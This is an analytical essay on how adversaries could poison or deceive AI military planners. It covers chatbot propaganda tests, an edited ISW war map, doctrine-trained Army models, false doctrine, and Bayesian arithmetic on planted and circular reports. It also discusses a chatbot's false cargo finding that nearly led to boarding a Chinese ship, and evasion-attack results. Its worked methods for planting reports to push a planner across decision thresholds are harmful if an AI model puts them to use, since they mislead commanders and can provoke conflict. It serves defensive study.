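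The newest results are better. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test that the American broadcaster ran with NewsGuard. They wrote 30 questions based on false narratives from China, Iran and Russia that first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots and four search engines, according to Abu-Fadel's *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (2026).

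On average, the chatbots debunked the false narratives about three-quarters of the time. Ordinary search results failed to challenge them more often than the chatbots did. NPR counted a search as a failure if all the relevant links on the first page gave only false information. The AI summaries above the search results did worse than the links below them. Google's summaries debunked most of the narratives, while Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of them. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the answers counted as failures gave useful context.

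The tests used different claims, tools and scoring, so they don't establish that the failure rate fell from a third to a quarter or less. An answer can also fail to debunk a claim without repeating it. Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) reported in July that researchers were still finding Russian outlets in chatbots' answers, and NPR found that chatbots cite state-controlled or state-aligned sites at about the same rate as search engines link to them. Chatbots do seem to handle such sources better than before. For example, when NPR's testers asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT's answer included a note that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media.

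For a military planner, the main weakness of the NPR test is its timing. Many of the narratives were weeks or months old, so a chatbot that searched well could find responses from fact-checkers and journalists. A false report about a brigade only has to go undetected until the reserves move. None of the published tests covered here asked chatbots about a false military report within an hour of when it first appeared, when a correction would not yet exist. The NPR test's questions were also all in English. NPR cites a study in Nature which found that chatbots describe China's government more favourably when the question is in Chinese, and a planner that collects in the adversary's language may have the same problem.

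### Impostor analysts and an edited war map

An adversary can sometimes impersonate a credible source instead of building one. Independent open-source analysts exposed several of the forged satellite pictures of the 2026 Iran war, so many people now trust them, including people who build collection software. An impostor account could copy an analyst's name, photograph and style, repost genuine work for a few weeks, and then publish one forgery at a useful moment.

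Such an account could help with both conditions. A well-known name may push a post up the search results, and a model may weight a post from "an analyst who correctly identified earlier strikes" more heavily than one from a stranger. The false identity is the weak point, because the real analyst can disown the post within minutes, and software that stores an account's permanent number as well as its display name would detect that the two accounts differ. That check is impossible if the database entry identifies the source only as "open-source analyst, reliable".

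A change to a source people already trust is harder to spot. The Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, publishes an interactive map of the front lines in Ukraine. In November 2025 the map briefly showed a Russian advance in the town of Myrnohrad that had not happened. The betting site Polymarket used the map to settle wagers on the war, including one on whether Russia would capture the town by the middle of the month. 404 Media's *Unauthorized edit to Ukraine's frontline maps point to Polymarket's war betting* reports that the false advance appeared just as the bet came due. Gamblers who had bet on a Russian capture won, and the advance then disappeared from the map.

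ISW (2025) confirmed an "unauthorized and unapproved edit", apologised, and said that staff had removed it before the next day's work began. Its statement did not mention betting. Responsible Statecraft attributes the edit to an apparent intervention by someone on ISW's staff. Meduza's *Ukrainian war tracking project DeepState accuses crypto prediction platform Polymarket* (2025) reports nearly 100 active wagers on the war that month, with almost $100 million at stake. Those wagers give a motive, but they do not prove who made the edit or why.

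Published accounts disagree about when the map was falsified. 404 Media dates the false advance to just before 10:48 UTC on 15 November, which was 5:48 a.m. in Washington. ISW dates the edit to the night of 15 to 16 November, Washington time, at least half a day later. Investigators would need to settle the time to identify which assessments used the false map, because an assessment from the afternoon of the 15th could have used it only if 404 Media's time is right.

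No public report says that the edit misled an army, and both sides in Ukraine had better information about Myrnohrad than a think tank did. The bet still shows what can happen when a decision rests on one trusted source. The map was wrong for only a few hours, but the bet came due during that time, and the later correction did not reverse the payout. An AI planner with authority to act could make the same mistake if it checked the map before an error was corrected.

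ISW now displays a note on the map while its staff are making changes, and another when the day's version is final. These notes help people who view the page, but software that imports only the coordinates of the front line might not pick them up.

### Routes into a military planner

There is no public case of any of this material changing a military plan. Some of it could plausibly reach planners, most directly through an officer who puts a chatbot's summary of the news into a briefing. Judging by NPR's evidence, a current chatbot would catch most well-known propaganda before it reached the briefing. It would be less reliable on an obscure claim about one town or unit, where it might find only Pravda sites and their imitators.

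Automatic collection removes even that filter. A crawler like the one the PLA asked for would store a Pravda article like any other page. It might also store 50 copies from 50 sites, and a planner that treated these as independent reports would be misled by circular reporting. The crawler would collect impostor analysts' posts in the same way. These posts are probably the greater danger for claims about today's events, since one well-timed post can reach the database within minutes, while the Pravda network mostly recycles what others have already published.

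A military's own satellites and listening posts could expose many false claims about where the brigade is, but they are little help in checking claims about politics, morale or the economy. Poisoned datasets are therefore the most worrying of these methods for the AI planners that militaries may build next. An agent that gathers its own statistics would work almost exactly as the agents in Gyevnár and colleagues' experiment did. The falsehood could stay in use for years, and it would reach the commander as the planner's own calculation, with no suspicious website cited. But the method works only if the agent can download public data, and a military could require staff to approve each new dataset first.

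Changing a trusted reference such as the ISW map takes more access than any of the other methods, because the attacker needs an insider or a stolen password. If many people use the reference every day, they would also discover the change quickly. A specialised reference with a few dozen readers, such as a register of bridge weight limits, might stay wrong for much longer.

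## Misleading doctrine and military writing

Doctrine, the official guidance on how a force fights, is another trusted reference, and a planner would use it to interpret much of what it reads elsewhere. Armies set doctrine out in manuals and argue about it in professional journals, strategy papers and exercise reports. A doctrine corpus is a collection of such texts that a planner learns from or consults.

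An AI planner would use its own side's doctrine to decide how to act, for example when to commit reserves, and the adversary's doctrine to predict what the adversary will do. To poison the doctrine of the planner's side, the adversary generally needs access to a controlled store. Planting misleading material in its own doctrine is much easier for the adversary to attempt, because it writes those texts and only has to publish them.

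### Language models built on doctrine

In *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain*, Ruiz and Sell (2024) describe TRACLM, a family of models from an analysis centre in US Army Futures Command. The centre had found that an ordinary open model handled Army jargon poorly. Its staff therefore downloaded more than 4,300 unclassified publications, about 80 million tokens of text, from the Army's public website and fine-tuned three generations of open models on them. For the third generation, they used a larger language model to turn the publications into about 500,000 questions and answers, then mixed these with about 300,000 from an open-source dataset.

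Anyone can read the manuals on the Army's website, but an adversary would need an insider or an intrusion to change one. The open-source questions and the original models came from outside the Army, so they might be easier to tamper with. The project's checks could miss a false passage in a manual. A language model rated the questions and answers for quality, which is different from checking them against the facts. The team's test suite also takes tasks from doctrine, so a model could be marked correct for repeating the false passage.

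A planner that looks up its own side's doctrine on the open web is more exposed, because a forger can post an altered manual on another site. In the 1970s, a forged US Army manual, FM 30-31B, contained instructions for American troops abroad to provoke left-wing groups into terrorism. American officials attributed it to the KGB. It was meant to influence public opinion, and its "top secret" marking showed it was fake, because the Army never classified field manuals that highly.

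Armies have long written guides to their opponents. In 1984 the US Army issued a 203-page manual on Soviet operations and tactics, the first of three volumes, which the Federation of American Scientists (2010) later put online. An AI model of an opponent would be an interactive version of such a guide. Poulson reports in *The next year of AI target analysis* that in January 2025 Aaron Tooke, the chief AI officer of Marine Corps Intelligence, proposed training AI "red cells" on Chinese and Russian doctrine. A red cell plays the enemy in a war game, and Tooke wanted it to do so more accurately. He made the proposal in a panel discussion, so it does not show that a programme exists. If the doctrine were misleading, officers would practise against a simulated enemy that fights differently from the real one, and might bring the same expectations to a real crisis.

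The Chinese patent that Haver describes, granted in May 2025, lists a "tactics and strategy guidelines dataset" among nine sources for its military language model. It is unclear from the name whose tactics these are. The design would use the nine datasets to build a set of training examples and a data store, updated in real time, that the model consults, so one misleading text could reach the model through both. Military specialists would check the training examples, but Haver mentions no such check for the store.

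### How one false text changes the reading of many events

While a false report concerns one event, such as the brigade's move to the border, a false doctrine text gives the planner a rule that it may apply to every later event of that kind.

Suppose the brigade's commanders also plan to invade an island across a narrow strait. They intend to load their ships first and clear the sea mines the night before they sail. But for several years, their manuals and journals have stated that a landing begins with two weeks of open minesweeping.

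Landing ships, trucks and fuel now start to fill the port. The planner's satellite data and ship tracks show the buildup correctly, and also show that nobody is sweeping mines. The planner looks up how the neighbour conducts a landing, finds that the first step, minesweeping, has not happened, and reports the buildup as an exercise.

Some invented numbers illustrate how much the manual could matter. Suppose the planner estimates that 20 of 100 build-ups like this one would lead to an invasion and 80 would be exercises, 72 of them without minesweeping. Without information about when an invader would start sweeping, it might estimate that sweeping would not yet have started in 10 of the 20 invasions. If no sweeping is seen in the strait, 82 cases remain, and 10 of them are invasions, so the chance of invasion is about 12%. If the planner relied on the manual, it might estimate that sweeping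 would not yet have started in only one of the 20 invasions. That would leave one invasion in 73 cases, or about 1.4%.

The manual makes the planner treat the absence of minesweepers as strong evidence of an exercise, without containing any false claim about the port. The same assumption can lead the planner to explain away later reports. If a field hospital arrives, for example, the planner may conclude that the exercise is realistic.

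The false manual is harder to disprove than a false report, which a satellite pass can disprove within hours. No photograph of the port can show that the manual is wrong, and the clearest disproof would be the invasion itself. The deception could still fail if the planner also considered signs that do not depend on the order of events, such as whether the ships were loading far more live ammunition than an exercise would need. The planner would also be safer treating doctrine as a description of what commanders usually do rather than as a fixed rule, because even an honest manual misleads when commanders depart from it.

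### Soviet and Russian ideas about false doctrine

Soviet and Russian military theorists considered this kind of deception long before language models existed. *Russia's Reflexive Control Theory and the Military* (Thomas, 2004) explains their theory of "reflexive control", which means giving an opponent specially prepared information so that he voluntarily makes the decision you want. In a 1995 article, Major General M. D. Ionov listed ways to influence an enemy's "decision-making algorithm", including "publishing a deliberately distorted doctrine" and systematically conducting games according to what looked like routine plans. In the port example, annual exercises that always began with minesweeping would seem to confirm the false manual.

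Thomas also cites a 1997 article by Colonel S. A. Komov, who described "pacification", in which one side convinces the other that its preparations for an attack are planned training. The commanders at the port would be combining Komov's method with Ionov's.

Another colonel, S. Leonenko, called the concepts and experience a commander uses to judge incoming information a "filter", and wrote that the main task is to find its weak link. A doctrine corpus would be part of an AI planner's filter. Leonenko thought computers could make a deception easier to see through because they process data quickly, but might also make it more likely to succeed because they lack human intuition.

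There is little direct evidence of such attacks. Thomas shows that theorists proposed distorted doctrine but gives no example of an army publishing it. His closest case is the Soviet Union, which paraded fake intercontinental missiles and prepared supporting evidence for Western intelligence services to find. According to Haver, Chinese military researchers worry about AI-generated fakes, including fake technical documents. Neither Thomas nor Haver describes a confirmed case of doctrine planted for an AI system to read, so the port example remains an inference.

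### What cheap talk can reveal

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that take no money or effort to make, do not bind the speaker and cannot be verified. In the standard model, from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), a sender knows something that a receiver does not and sends a message, and the receiver then chooses an action that affects them both. Messages can carry more information when the two sides want more similar things.

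*Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture notes by Wolitzky (2024), explains that cheap talk helps neither side when their interests are completely opposed. In every equilibrium (an outcome in which neither side gains by changing its strategy), each side does only as well as it would under "babbling", in which messages have no connection with the truth and the receiver ignores them. Cheap talk is also uninformative when the receiver must choose between two actions and the sender prefers the same one whatever the truth is. The commanders are in roughly this position, because they want the island's defenders to relax whether the ships are loading for an exercise or an invasion. Their statements about how landings begin should therefore carry almost no weight.

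Opponents share some interests, though, such as avoiding an accidental war. Suppose a government knows how strongly it would respond to a border incursion, on a scale from 0 to 1, and wants its rival to overestimate this by a small amount, *b*. The rival would not believe an exact figure, because the government would exaggerate it. The government can credibly say only which range the figure falls in. Wolitzky derives the ranges for a simple case in which every value is equally likely beforehand and losses grow with the square of the error. In that case, each range must be 4*b* wider than the one below it.

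*Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), a benchmark for the honesty of language models, calculates the most detailed credible message for several values of *b*:

| Desired overestimate (*b*) | Number of ranges | Width of the highest range |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.263 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.490 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.653 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.740 |

When the conflict of interest is 0.12, the government can credibly say only whether its response would be below or above 0.26. At 0.25 or above, the formula leaves a single range, so the message conveys no information. Even a modest conflict of interest therefore removes most of the detail, and a planner should distrust precise claims in a rival's published doctrine more than broad ones.

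### Other readers and costly exercises

A manual differs from a message to an enemy because the army's own officers also have to use it. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) shows that a second audience can keep a speaker honest. In its model, public statements can be credible if, whatever the truth is, the speaker's gains and losses from both audiences believing it add up to at least zero. Suppose an army gains 5 when its officers know the true order of a landing and loses 3 when its enemy knows it. The total is 2, so the army has reason to publish an honest manual. If it gains 3 and loses 5, the total is −2 and the enemy's presence makes honest publication impossible, which the paper calls "subversion".

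This protection disappears if the army can correct the manual in private. Commanders might publish the false sequence and give the true one to a few human planners in a classified annex. A secret correction would be harder for a basic manual that thousands of junior officers train with than for a journal article on strategy. An AI planner could reasonably trust the manual more, provided it had information on who actually used each text.

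Actions can also support a published claim. Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, studies a sender who can both talk freely and send other messages that are costly to falsify. As the cost of falsifying them shrinks, the situation approaches ordinary cheap talk. An exercise that starts with minesweeping takes ships, fuel and training time, so it is better evidence than an article. But commanders may consider a few days of unnecessary minesweeping each year well worthwhile if they expect the false sequence to help them capture an island.

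### Whether readers discount what opponents write

These models assume a reader who understands the sender's motives and allows for them, which people often fail to do. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) cites experiments in which receivers trusted messages too much even though they knew the sender's incentives.

Language models may have a similar weakness. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models on 24 tasks that involved avoiding dangerous websites, spotting online scams and choosing safe software fixes. Without advice, the models' average success rates were between 67% and 74%. Advice from another model that was covertly meant to make them fail lowered their success rate by about 41 percentage points on average. When asked to rate the suggested actions, the models could generally tell good advice from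 bad, but they often failed to use that ability when they acted.

*Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) found that models attributed kinder and less malicious motives to a whistle-blower than people did. If models judge hostile armies the same way, an AI planner might read their journals too charitably. Neither study used military texts, and the advisers in the first gave direct suggestions, which doctrine does not. A planner instructed to treat a rival's publications as possible deception might do better.

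In Leonenko's theory, a side that models its opponent but assumes that the opponent is not modelling it in return has a "degree of reflex" of one. A planner that mistakenly reads a rival's journals as candid would be at this level. A rival that writes those journals with the planner in mind is at degree two.

### Selective publication and withdrawal

The commanders could also mislead the planner without writing anything false. Suppose their army has two genuine manuals on landings, one that begins with minesweeping and one that begins with a surprise crossing. If they publish the first and classify the second, every document the planner finds will be authentic, so checking for forgeries will not reveal the deception.

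*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes this situation, in which a sender can withhold information but cannot lie, from cheap talk. In theory, withholding should fail. Frechette (2017) summarises the prediction as "unraveling", in which all the information comes out. The sender with the most reassuring information discloses it, so readers think worse of everyone who stays silent. The sender with the next most reassuring information then has a reason to disclose, and this continues until only the sender with the worst news has no reason to.

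Military secrecy is unlikely to unravel in this way. Readers may not know that the second manual exists. Even if they suspect it does, its absence is weak evidence of a planned attack, because armies keep so many harmless documents secret. Retrieval makes the problem worse, because a search returns texts that are in the store and doesn't show which ones are missing. A planner could find 20 articles about minesweeping and conclude that the subject was well covered.

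Withdrawing a published text can create the same gap later. If the surprise-crossing manual had been public for years, the commanders could take it offline before the invasion. A planner that searched the live web would then find only the other manual. One that kept its own copy would still have the text, and the removal might be a warning, although texts also disappear for ordinary reasons, such as a redesigned website or a new edition.

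## How planted signals change an assessment and then a plan

A planner that trusted the false landing manual would misread a single clue, the absence of minesweepers. In most crises, the planner would combine several reports, and the damage from a planted one would depend on how the fusion step counted it.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for how far evidence should change a probability, gives a way to measure that damage. A planner built on a language model may never use it and may just write that an attack is "likely", but the rule still shows what a sound answer would be under stated assumptions. All the probabilities in the examples below are invented.

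### Three reports of an attack

Before any reports arrive, the staff opposite the brigade think there is a 5% chance of an attack this week, a starting estimate called the prior. Then a satellite picture, a video clip and a radio intercept all point to an attack. Each source would produce such a report with probability 0.8 if an attack were coming and 0.2 if it were not. Dividing 0.8 by 0.2 gives a likelihood ratio of 4, which measures how strongly one report favours an attack.

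A 5% chance of an attack is odds of 1 to 19. Each independent report multiplies the first number by 4, so three reports multiply it by 64. The odds become 64 to 19, and the probability of an attack rises to 64/83, or 77%.

That figure is right only if the reports are independent, meaning that an error in one doesn't make errors in the others more likely. Suppose the clip was the only observation and the other two reports repeated it. The staff should then multiply by 4 only once, which gives odds of 4 to 19, or 17%. The copies add no evidence because they would have appeared whether or not the clip was accurate.

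Now suppose there is a 30% chance that, with no attack coming, an adversary has planted all three reports. The calculation needs the probability of seeing three such reports in each case:

- If an attack is coming, all three sources report it with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512.
- If no attack is coming, the probability is 0.3 for planting, plus 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0056 for three honest mistakes. The total is 0.3056.

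Dividing 0.512 by 0.3056 gives a likelihood ratio of only 1.68 for all three reports together. The odds of an attack become 1.68 to 19, a probability of 8%.

A 30% chance of planting is high, but a much smaller one would still matter. At 5%, the answer would be 32%, and at 1% it would be 60%. Three honest sources would all be wrong on the same day less than 1% of the time, so planting is a more likely explanation for a false alarm than coincidence, even if the chance of planting is only 1%.

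### When more agreement lowers the estimate

Further agreeing reports make the gap between these calculations wider. In the last column below, the adversary plants every report, however many there are:

| Agreeing reports | All independent | All from one source | 30% chance of planting if no attack is coming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 17% | 8.7% |
| 2 | 46% | 17% | 9.3% |
| 3 | 77% | 17% | 8.1% |
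| 4 | 93% | 17% | 6.7% |
| 5 | 98% | 17% | 5.4% |
| 6 | 99.5% | 17% | 4.4% |

With the sixth report, the estimate falls below the staff's initial 5%. Six honest sources would all detect a real attack only 26% of the time, because each misses one attack in five. There is a 30% chance that an adversary has planted all six reports, in which case they always agree. Planting is therefore slightly more likely to produce six matching reports than a real attack is.

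This result depends on strong assumptions. The adversary plants reports only when no attack is coming, controls every source and never fails. Honest sources make mistakes independently. The staff also know they had exactly six sources, so they would have noticed if one had stayed silent.

Relaxing the assumptions weakens the effect. If each planted report had a 90% chance of getting through, the estimate would not fall below the prior until the eleventh report. If planting were equally likely whether or not an attack was coming, the estimate would never fall below the prior. In that case, six reports would give an estimate of about 8%, and further reports would bring it back down towards 5%.

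Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, analysed this kind of paradox in general. Their simplest example is a Roman pot dug up in Britain, which is equally likely to have been made in Britain or Italy. A laboratory test for British clay is wrong 30% of the time, so the archaeologists repeat it. But 1% of pots come from workshops that added the tested substance to their clay, and those pots test positive 90% of the time wherever they were made. Five positive results in a row give about 95% confidence that the pot is British. After that, each further positive makes it more likely that the pot came from one of these workshops, and confidence falls back towards 50%.

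Gunn and colleagues call the unusual workshop a "hidden failure state". They also applied the idea to police line-ups, using error rates from an experiment in which witnesses identified the guilty person 52% of the time. They assumed that 1% of line-ups are so biased that witnesses choose the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. Confidence in the suspect's guilt then peaks at three unanimous witnesses and never reaches 95%. If only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, confidence peaks at five witnesses, and ten unanimous witnesses are less convincing than three.

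These failures are accidents, whereas an adversary chooses when to deceive. The paper comes closest to that situation in its cryptography example, where software tests whether a large number is prime. Each repetition of the test should catch a false prime at least 75% of the time, so enough repetitions should make an error almost impossible. But a single memory fault could make the software accept every number, and Gunn and colleagues put the chance of one at about 2.6 in 10 trillion over a month. Repeating the test cannot reduce the risk of error below that. When an opponent supplies the number, Gunn and colleagues also stop using the usual odds that a number is prime, because an opponent would pick a false one that is hard to catch. A military planner has the same problem with the 0.2 in the example. Staff might have measured that false-alarm rate on ordinary days, and it would be a poor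 guide to a day the adversary had prepared for.

Weak evidence can also be suspicious if better evidence should have been easy to get. *The paradoxical nature of easily improvable evidence* (2022) uses a model that separates weak experiments from strong ones to describe cases in which an additional favourable result lowers the probability of a hypothesis. Psychologists have seen people become less convinced of a claim after hearing weak evidence for it, and usually explain this as an error of judgement, but the paper's paradox arises within ordinary probability. For example, if an analyst has ten blurry clips of the brigade from a town where everyone has a good phone camera, an eleventh blurry clip might reasonably make the analyst more doubtful.

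### Circular reporting before and after AI

The 17% column describes circular reporting, which misled intelligence services long before they used AI. Between October 2001 and March 2002, the CIA received three reports that Iraq had arranged to buy uranium from Niger. All three came from one foreign service, widely identified as Italy's. France later told Washington that it too had information about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger. To an analyst in Washington, the claim seemed to be gaining support.

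In March 2003, the International Atomic Energy Agency told the UN Security Council that the documents behind the story were forgeries. According to the US Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 report on pre-war intelligence, the French assessment rested on the same documents. So the French report should have counted for almost nothing once the CIA had the Italian ones. (Britain said that it had separate intelligence, and an official British review accepted this in 2004.)

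This mistake is easy to make because intelligence services conceal where reports came from to protect their informants, so the recipient of two reports often cannot tell that they share an origin. The confusion over Niger happened without computers. Machine summaries could cause the same mistake with open sources, even though anyone who reads the original text can usually see where it came from.

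Suppose a resident posts a photograph and says he saw "about 40 army lorries" on the border road. A local news site repeats the claim and credits the post. A second site rewrites that article, and a well-known analyst shares the rewritten version with a comment. Someone who read all four would probably notice the same number, the same photograph and the link back to the resident.

Now a language model reduces each text to one line for the database. The entries might read "40 military trucks reported on border road", "local media report army convoy", "dozens of vehicles moving towards border" and "analyst notes build-up". The model has left out the link, the photograph and the phrase "according to a resident". A program that looked for duplicate text would find none, and the rewording makes the copies look more like separate observations, since independent witnesses would describe a convoy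 in different words.

If the planner counts the four entries as independent, its estimate of the probability of an attack rises from 5% to 93%. But all four come from one resident's post, which justifies an estimate of only 17%, or less if he might be working for the other side. The planner's own briefing could then be counted as a fifth entry.

A planner can allow for copied reports without knowing for certain which ones are copies. If the second and third reports each have a 50% chance of repeating what came before, each has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 (0.9 divided by 0.6) instead of 4. The three reports together then raise the estimate to 32%. But the planner needs some basis for that 50%, and a one-line summary without provenance doesn't provide one.

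### How language models treat repetition and conflict

Several of the experiments described earlier bear on whether a language model would make these mistakes, although they were mostly designed to answer other questions. In one version of Zou and colleagues' attack, the model gave the false answer at a higher rate than the planted texts' share of the retrieved texts. This result does not cleanly measure how the model weighed competing claims, because the other texts did not always contain the right answer.

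Robinson and colleagues' advice tests and Gyevnár and colleagues' audits show more consistently that models can judge a source when asked to, but often don't otherwise. This suggests that an AI planner might recognise four copies of one post if its instructions required it to trace each report to its origin, but otherwise count them as four reports.

Conflicting documents cause a different error. When chatbots in Alyukov and colleagues' audit treated a Pravda claim as one side of "conflicting reports", they gave a fabricated story and a well-sourced denial about the same weight as evidence. That error would be enough for an adversary who wants to delay a decision.

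None of these experiments used a military planner, and none measured how a model's probability of an attack changed as copies of one report accumulated. A war game could do both. The organisers would give a planner the same crisis with one report of a convoy, then with three copies of that report, then with three independent reports. They would record its estimated probability of an attack and its recommended action each time. A sound planner would give nearly the same answer for one report as for three copies. The organisers could then add a false report from a source with a poor record and see whether the planner discounted it without being told to.

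A test like this should start from raw material rather than tidy summaries. If the organisers write the file themselves and label every item with its source, they have already done the hardest part of the planner's work.

### The Chinese ship

The closest public case of a false finding passing through a real military system is the near-boarding of a Chinese ship in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. As far as the public knows, a chatbot made an error and an analyst failed to catch it. Nobody has reported that an adversary planted anything.

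Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* says that an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on a ship's cargo manifest, which had come from the command's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence from government databases and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme.

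CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. A former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", so the difference may not matter much.

The analyst then used AI a second time, to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. Schuler (2026) notes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, commanders treated the report as accurate and began preparing to stop the vessel. Military aircraft were already in the air, and two of CNN's four sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board.

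Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report. They discovered that the analyst had used AI to produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and they called off the boarding. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying.

TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* points out that it is not known which checks, if any, the report went through before it reached the boarding force, or whether the analyst knew that the chatbot had added its own interpretation. It is also unclear what made officials look again. They may have followed a routine step before any boarding, which would probably catch the next error too, or someone may have happened to doubt the report.

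The evidence for the episode is thinner than the amount of coverage suggests, because Ynetnews, gCaptain, The Maritime Executive and the others all relied on one CNN report with four anonymous sources. The details also changed in the retelling. TechRadar's headline has the false report placing "nuclear arms on board", where CNN described components of a weapons programme. The Pentagon and the Pacific special operations headquarters did not respond to CNN, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, did not immediately answer a request for comment either.

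Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have since asked for inspectors general to investigate. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* reports that their letter also cites press accounts of a strike on Minab, in Iran, in which an AI targeting platform relied on outdated geographical data. The material the senators released does not independently confirm either failure. An inspector general with access to the chatbot's records could determine what was in the sources and what the model added.

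If CNN's account is right, the false claim passed through at least four stages (the chatbot's answer, the analyst, the formatted report and the commanders) before anyone checked it. It seems to have gained authority along the way without any new evidence. The conclusion about the cargo came from the chatbot, but readers would have seen that the final report drew on both open sources and signals intelligence, which sounds like two sources in agreement.

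People were also in a position to stop it. Preparing to board a ship takes hours, which gave officials time to reread the report. According to Ynetnews, no single set of rules defines how staff must verify AI-generated information before using it in operations, so the check may have depended on the people involved. An AI planner with authority to act would not have paused in this way unless its designers had built in a delay. One of CNN's sources also said this was not an isolated case.

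Poisoning would probably have been harder to catch. The officials seem to have found the error by comparing the report with the underlying intelligence, which did not support the claim. If an adversary had planted a false cargo record for the chatbot to find, the report would have matched its source and passed that check. To catch the falsehood, the officials would have needed to ask who wrote the record.

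### Decision thresholds

The ship report only had to make a nuclear cargo seem likely enough to justify launching aircraft. Any plan has such thresholds, written or unwritten, and an attacker can change the plan by pushing an estimate across one.

A threshold depends on how harmful each of the two possible mistakes would be. Suppose moving the reserves to the border needlessly does 1 unit of harm, while leaving them in place when an attack comes does 9. Moving them is worthwhile when the chance of an attack exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%. Below that, the planner just orders another satellite pass. For full mobilisation, suppose the two mistakes are equally harmful. The threshold is then 50%.

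With these thresholds, the same three reports lead to three different plans:

| How the planner treats the reports | Chance of attack | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent reports | 77% | Mobilise |
| One report and two copies | 17% | Move the reserves |
| A 30% chance of planting if no attack is coming | 8% | Order another satellite pass |

An adversary needs to plant only weak evidence to get the reserves moved. Raising the estimate from 5% to 10% takes a likelihood ratio of about 2.1, and a single believed report has a ratio of 4. If tension has already raised the prior to 8%, a ratio of 1.3 is enough to reach 10%, so a rumour might be sufficient.

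Triggering mobilisation takes more false reports, but the adversary does not have to plant all of them. Two honest but mistaken reports would raise the estimate to 46%, just under the threshold, and one planted report would then raise it to 77%. The best time to plant a report is therefore when there is already real uncertainty. Investigators would also be confused later, because most of the reports behind the wrong decision would be honest ones.

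The same arithmetic works for an adversary who wants to hide a real attack. Suppose three genuine reports have raised the estimate to 77%, and the commanders plant a picture of full barracks that is as strong as one genuine report but points the other way, with a likelihood ratio of one quarter. The estimate drops to 46%, and the planner cancels the mobilisation but still moves the reserves. To prevent that too, the commanders would need three reassuring signals that look independent, since two would only lower the estimate to 17%.

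Thresholds are also vulnerable to manipulation when they depend on recent data. At the airfield, the commanders changed the threshold by shifting the baseline, without altering the evidence.

Gunn and colleagues argue that a decision rule based on a probability threshold needs an upper limit as well as a lower one, because too much agreement can signal a hidden failure. Their precedent is the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which tried most capital cases with 23 judges. At least 13 had to vote for a death sentence, but if all 23 did, the defendant went free. Their model suggests this rule could have substantially reduced wrongful convictions, though they caution that judges who talked to each other would not have voted independently.

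A planner that copied the rule directly and dismissed every unanimous warning would be dangerous. In the six-report example, all the honest sources would agree in about a quarter of real attacks, and the planner would ignore those warnings. An upper limit on agreement makes more sense as a signal to stop and check.

A planner that expected planted reports always to agree would also be easy to fool. If five of the six sources reported an attack and the sixth did not, the planner would conclude that none of the reports had been planted, and its estimate would jump from 4.4% to 95%. An adversary who knew this would plant five reports and leave one source alone.

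Once an estimate has crossed a threshold, correcting it later may not restore the old situation. If the planner moves the reserves because of a planted report, the neighbouring government may see them arrive and send the real brigade to meet them. The next satellite picture would show a real column on the border road, and the planner would be right to raise its estimate.

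## What an attacker can and cannot control

A planted report can provoke a larger reaction than the attacker intended. Commanders who only wanted to tie down the other side's reserves for a week may face a confrontation if the report leads to a real column on the border road. To get only the effect they want, they need to know how the planner works, deliver a false item to it, find out whether it accepted the item, and keep the effect from spreading to other decisions. Researchers have tested the first two requirements in some detail, but the evidence on the last two is mostly reasoning and a little history.

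### What the attacker needs to know

An adversary can learn a lot about a planner's sources from contracts, patents and the press. It is much harder to find out which questions the staff ask, what instructions the designers gave the model, and how high the risk of attack must be before a commander moves the reserves.

*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022) measured how much an attacker's missing knowledge matters when the target is image software. The study, written for the American research organisation RAND, uses a hypothetical search for a valuable enemy asset, in which AI sifts photographs, radar images and intercepted signals. The enemy tries to hide the asset with evasion attacks, which exploit flaws in the models.

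For their first experiment, they trained a simple network to classify small everyday pictures, then altered the pixels to make it fail. They varied what the attacker knew:

| What the attacker knew | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the weights | 8% |
| The training data and the network's design | 10% |
| The design only | 15% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

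Without an attack, accuracy was 73%. An attacker who knew nothing about the model did almost as much damage as one with a complete copy, because an attack built on one model often works on another. The attacker without a copy mainly had to do more work, collecting and labeling a separate dataset. However, the test made the attack easier by letting the attacker change the pixels directly, which in practice would require breaking into the network that carries the pictures.

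### Hiding a Jeep from a drone

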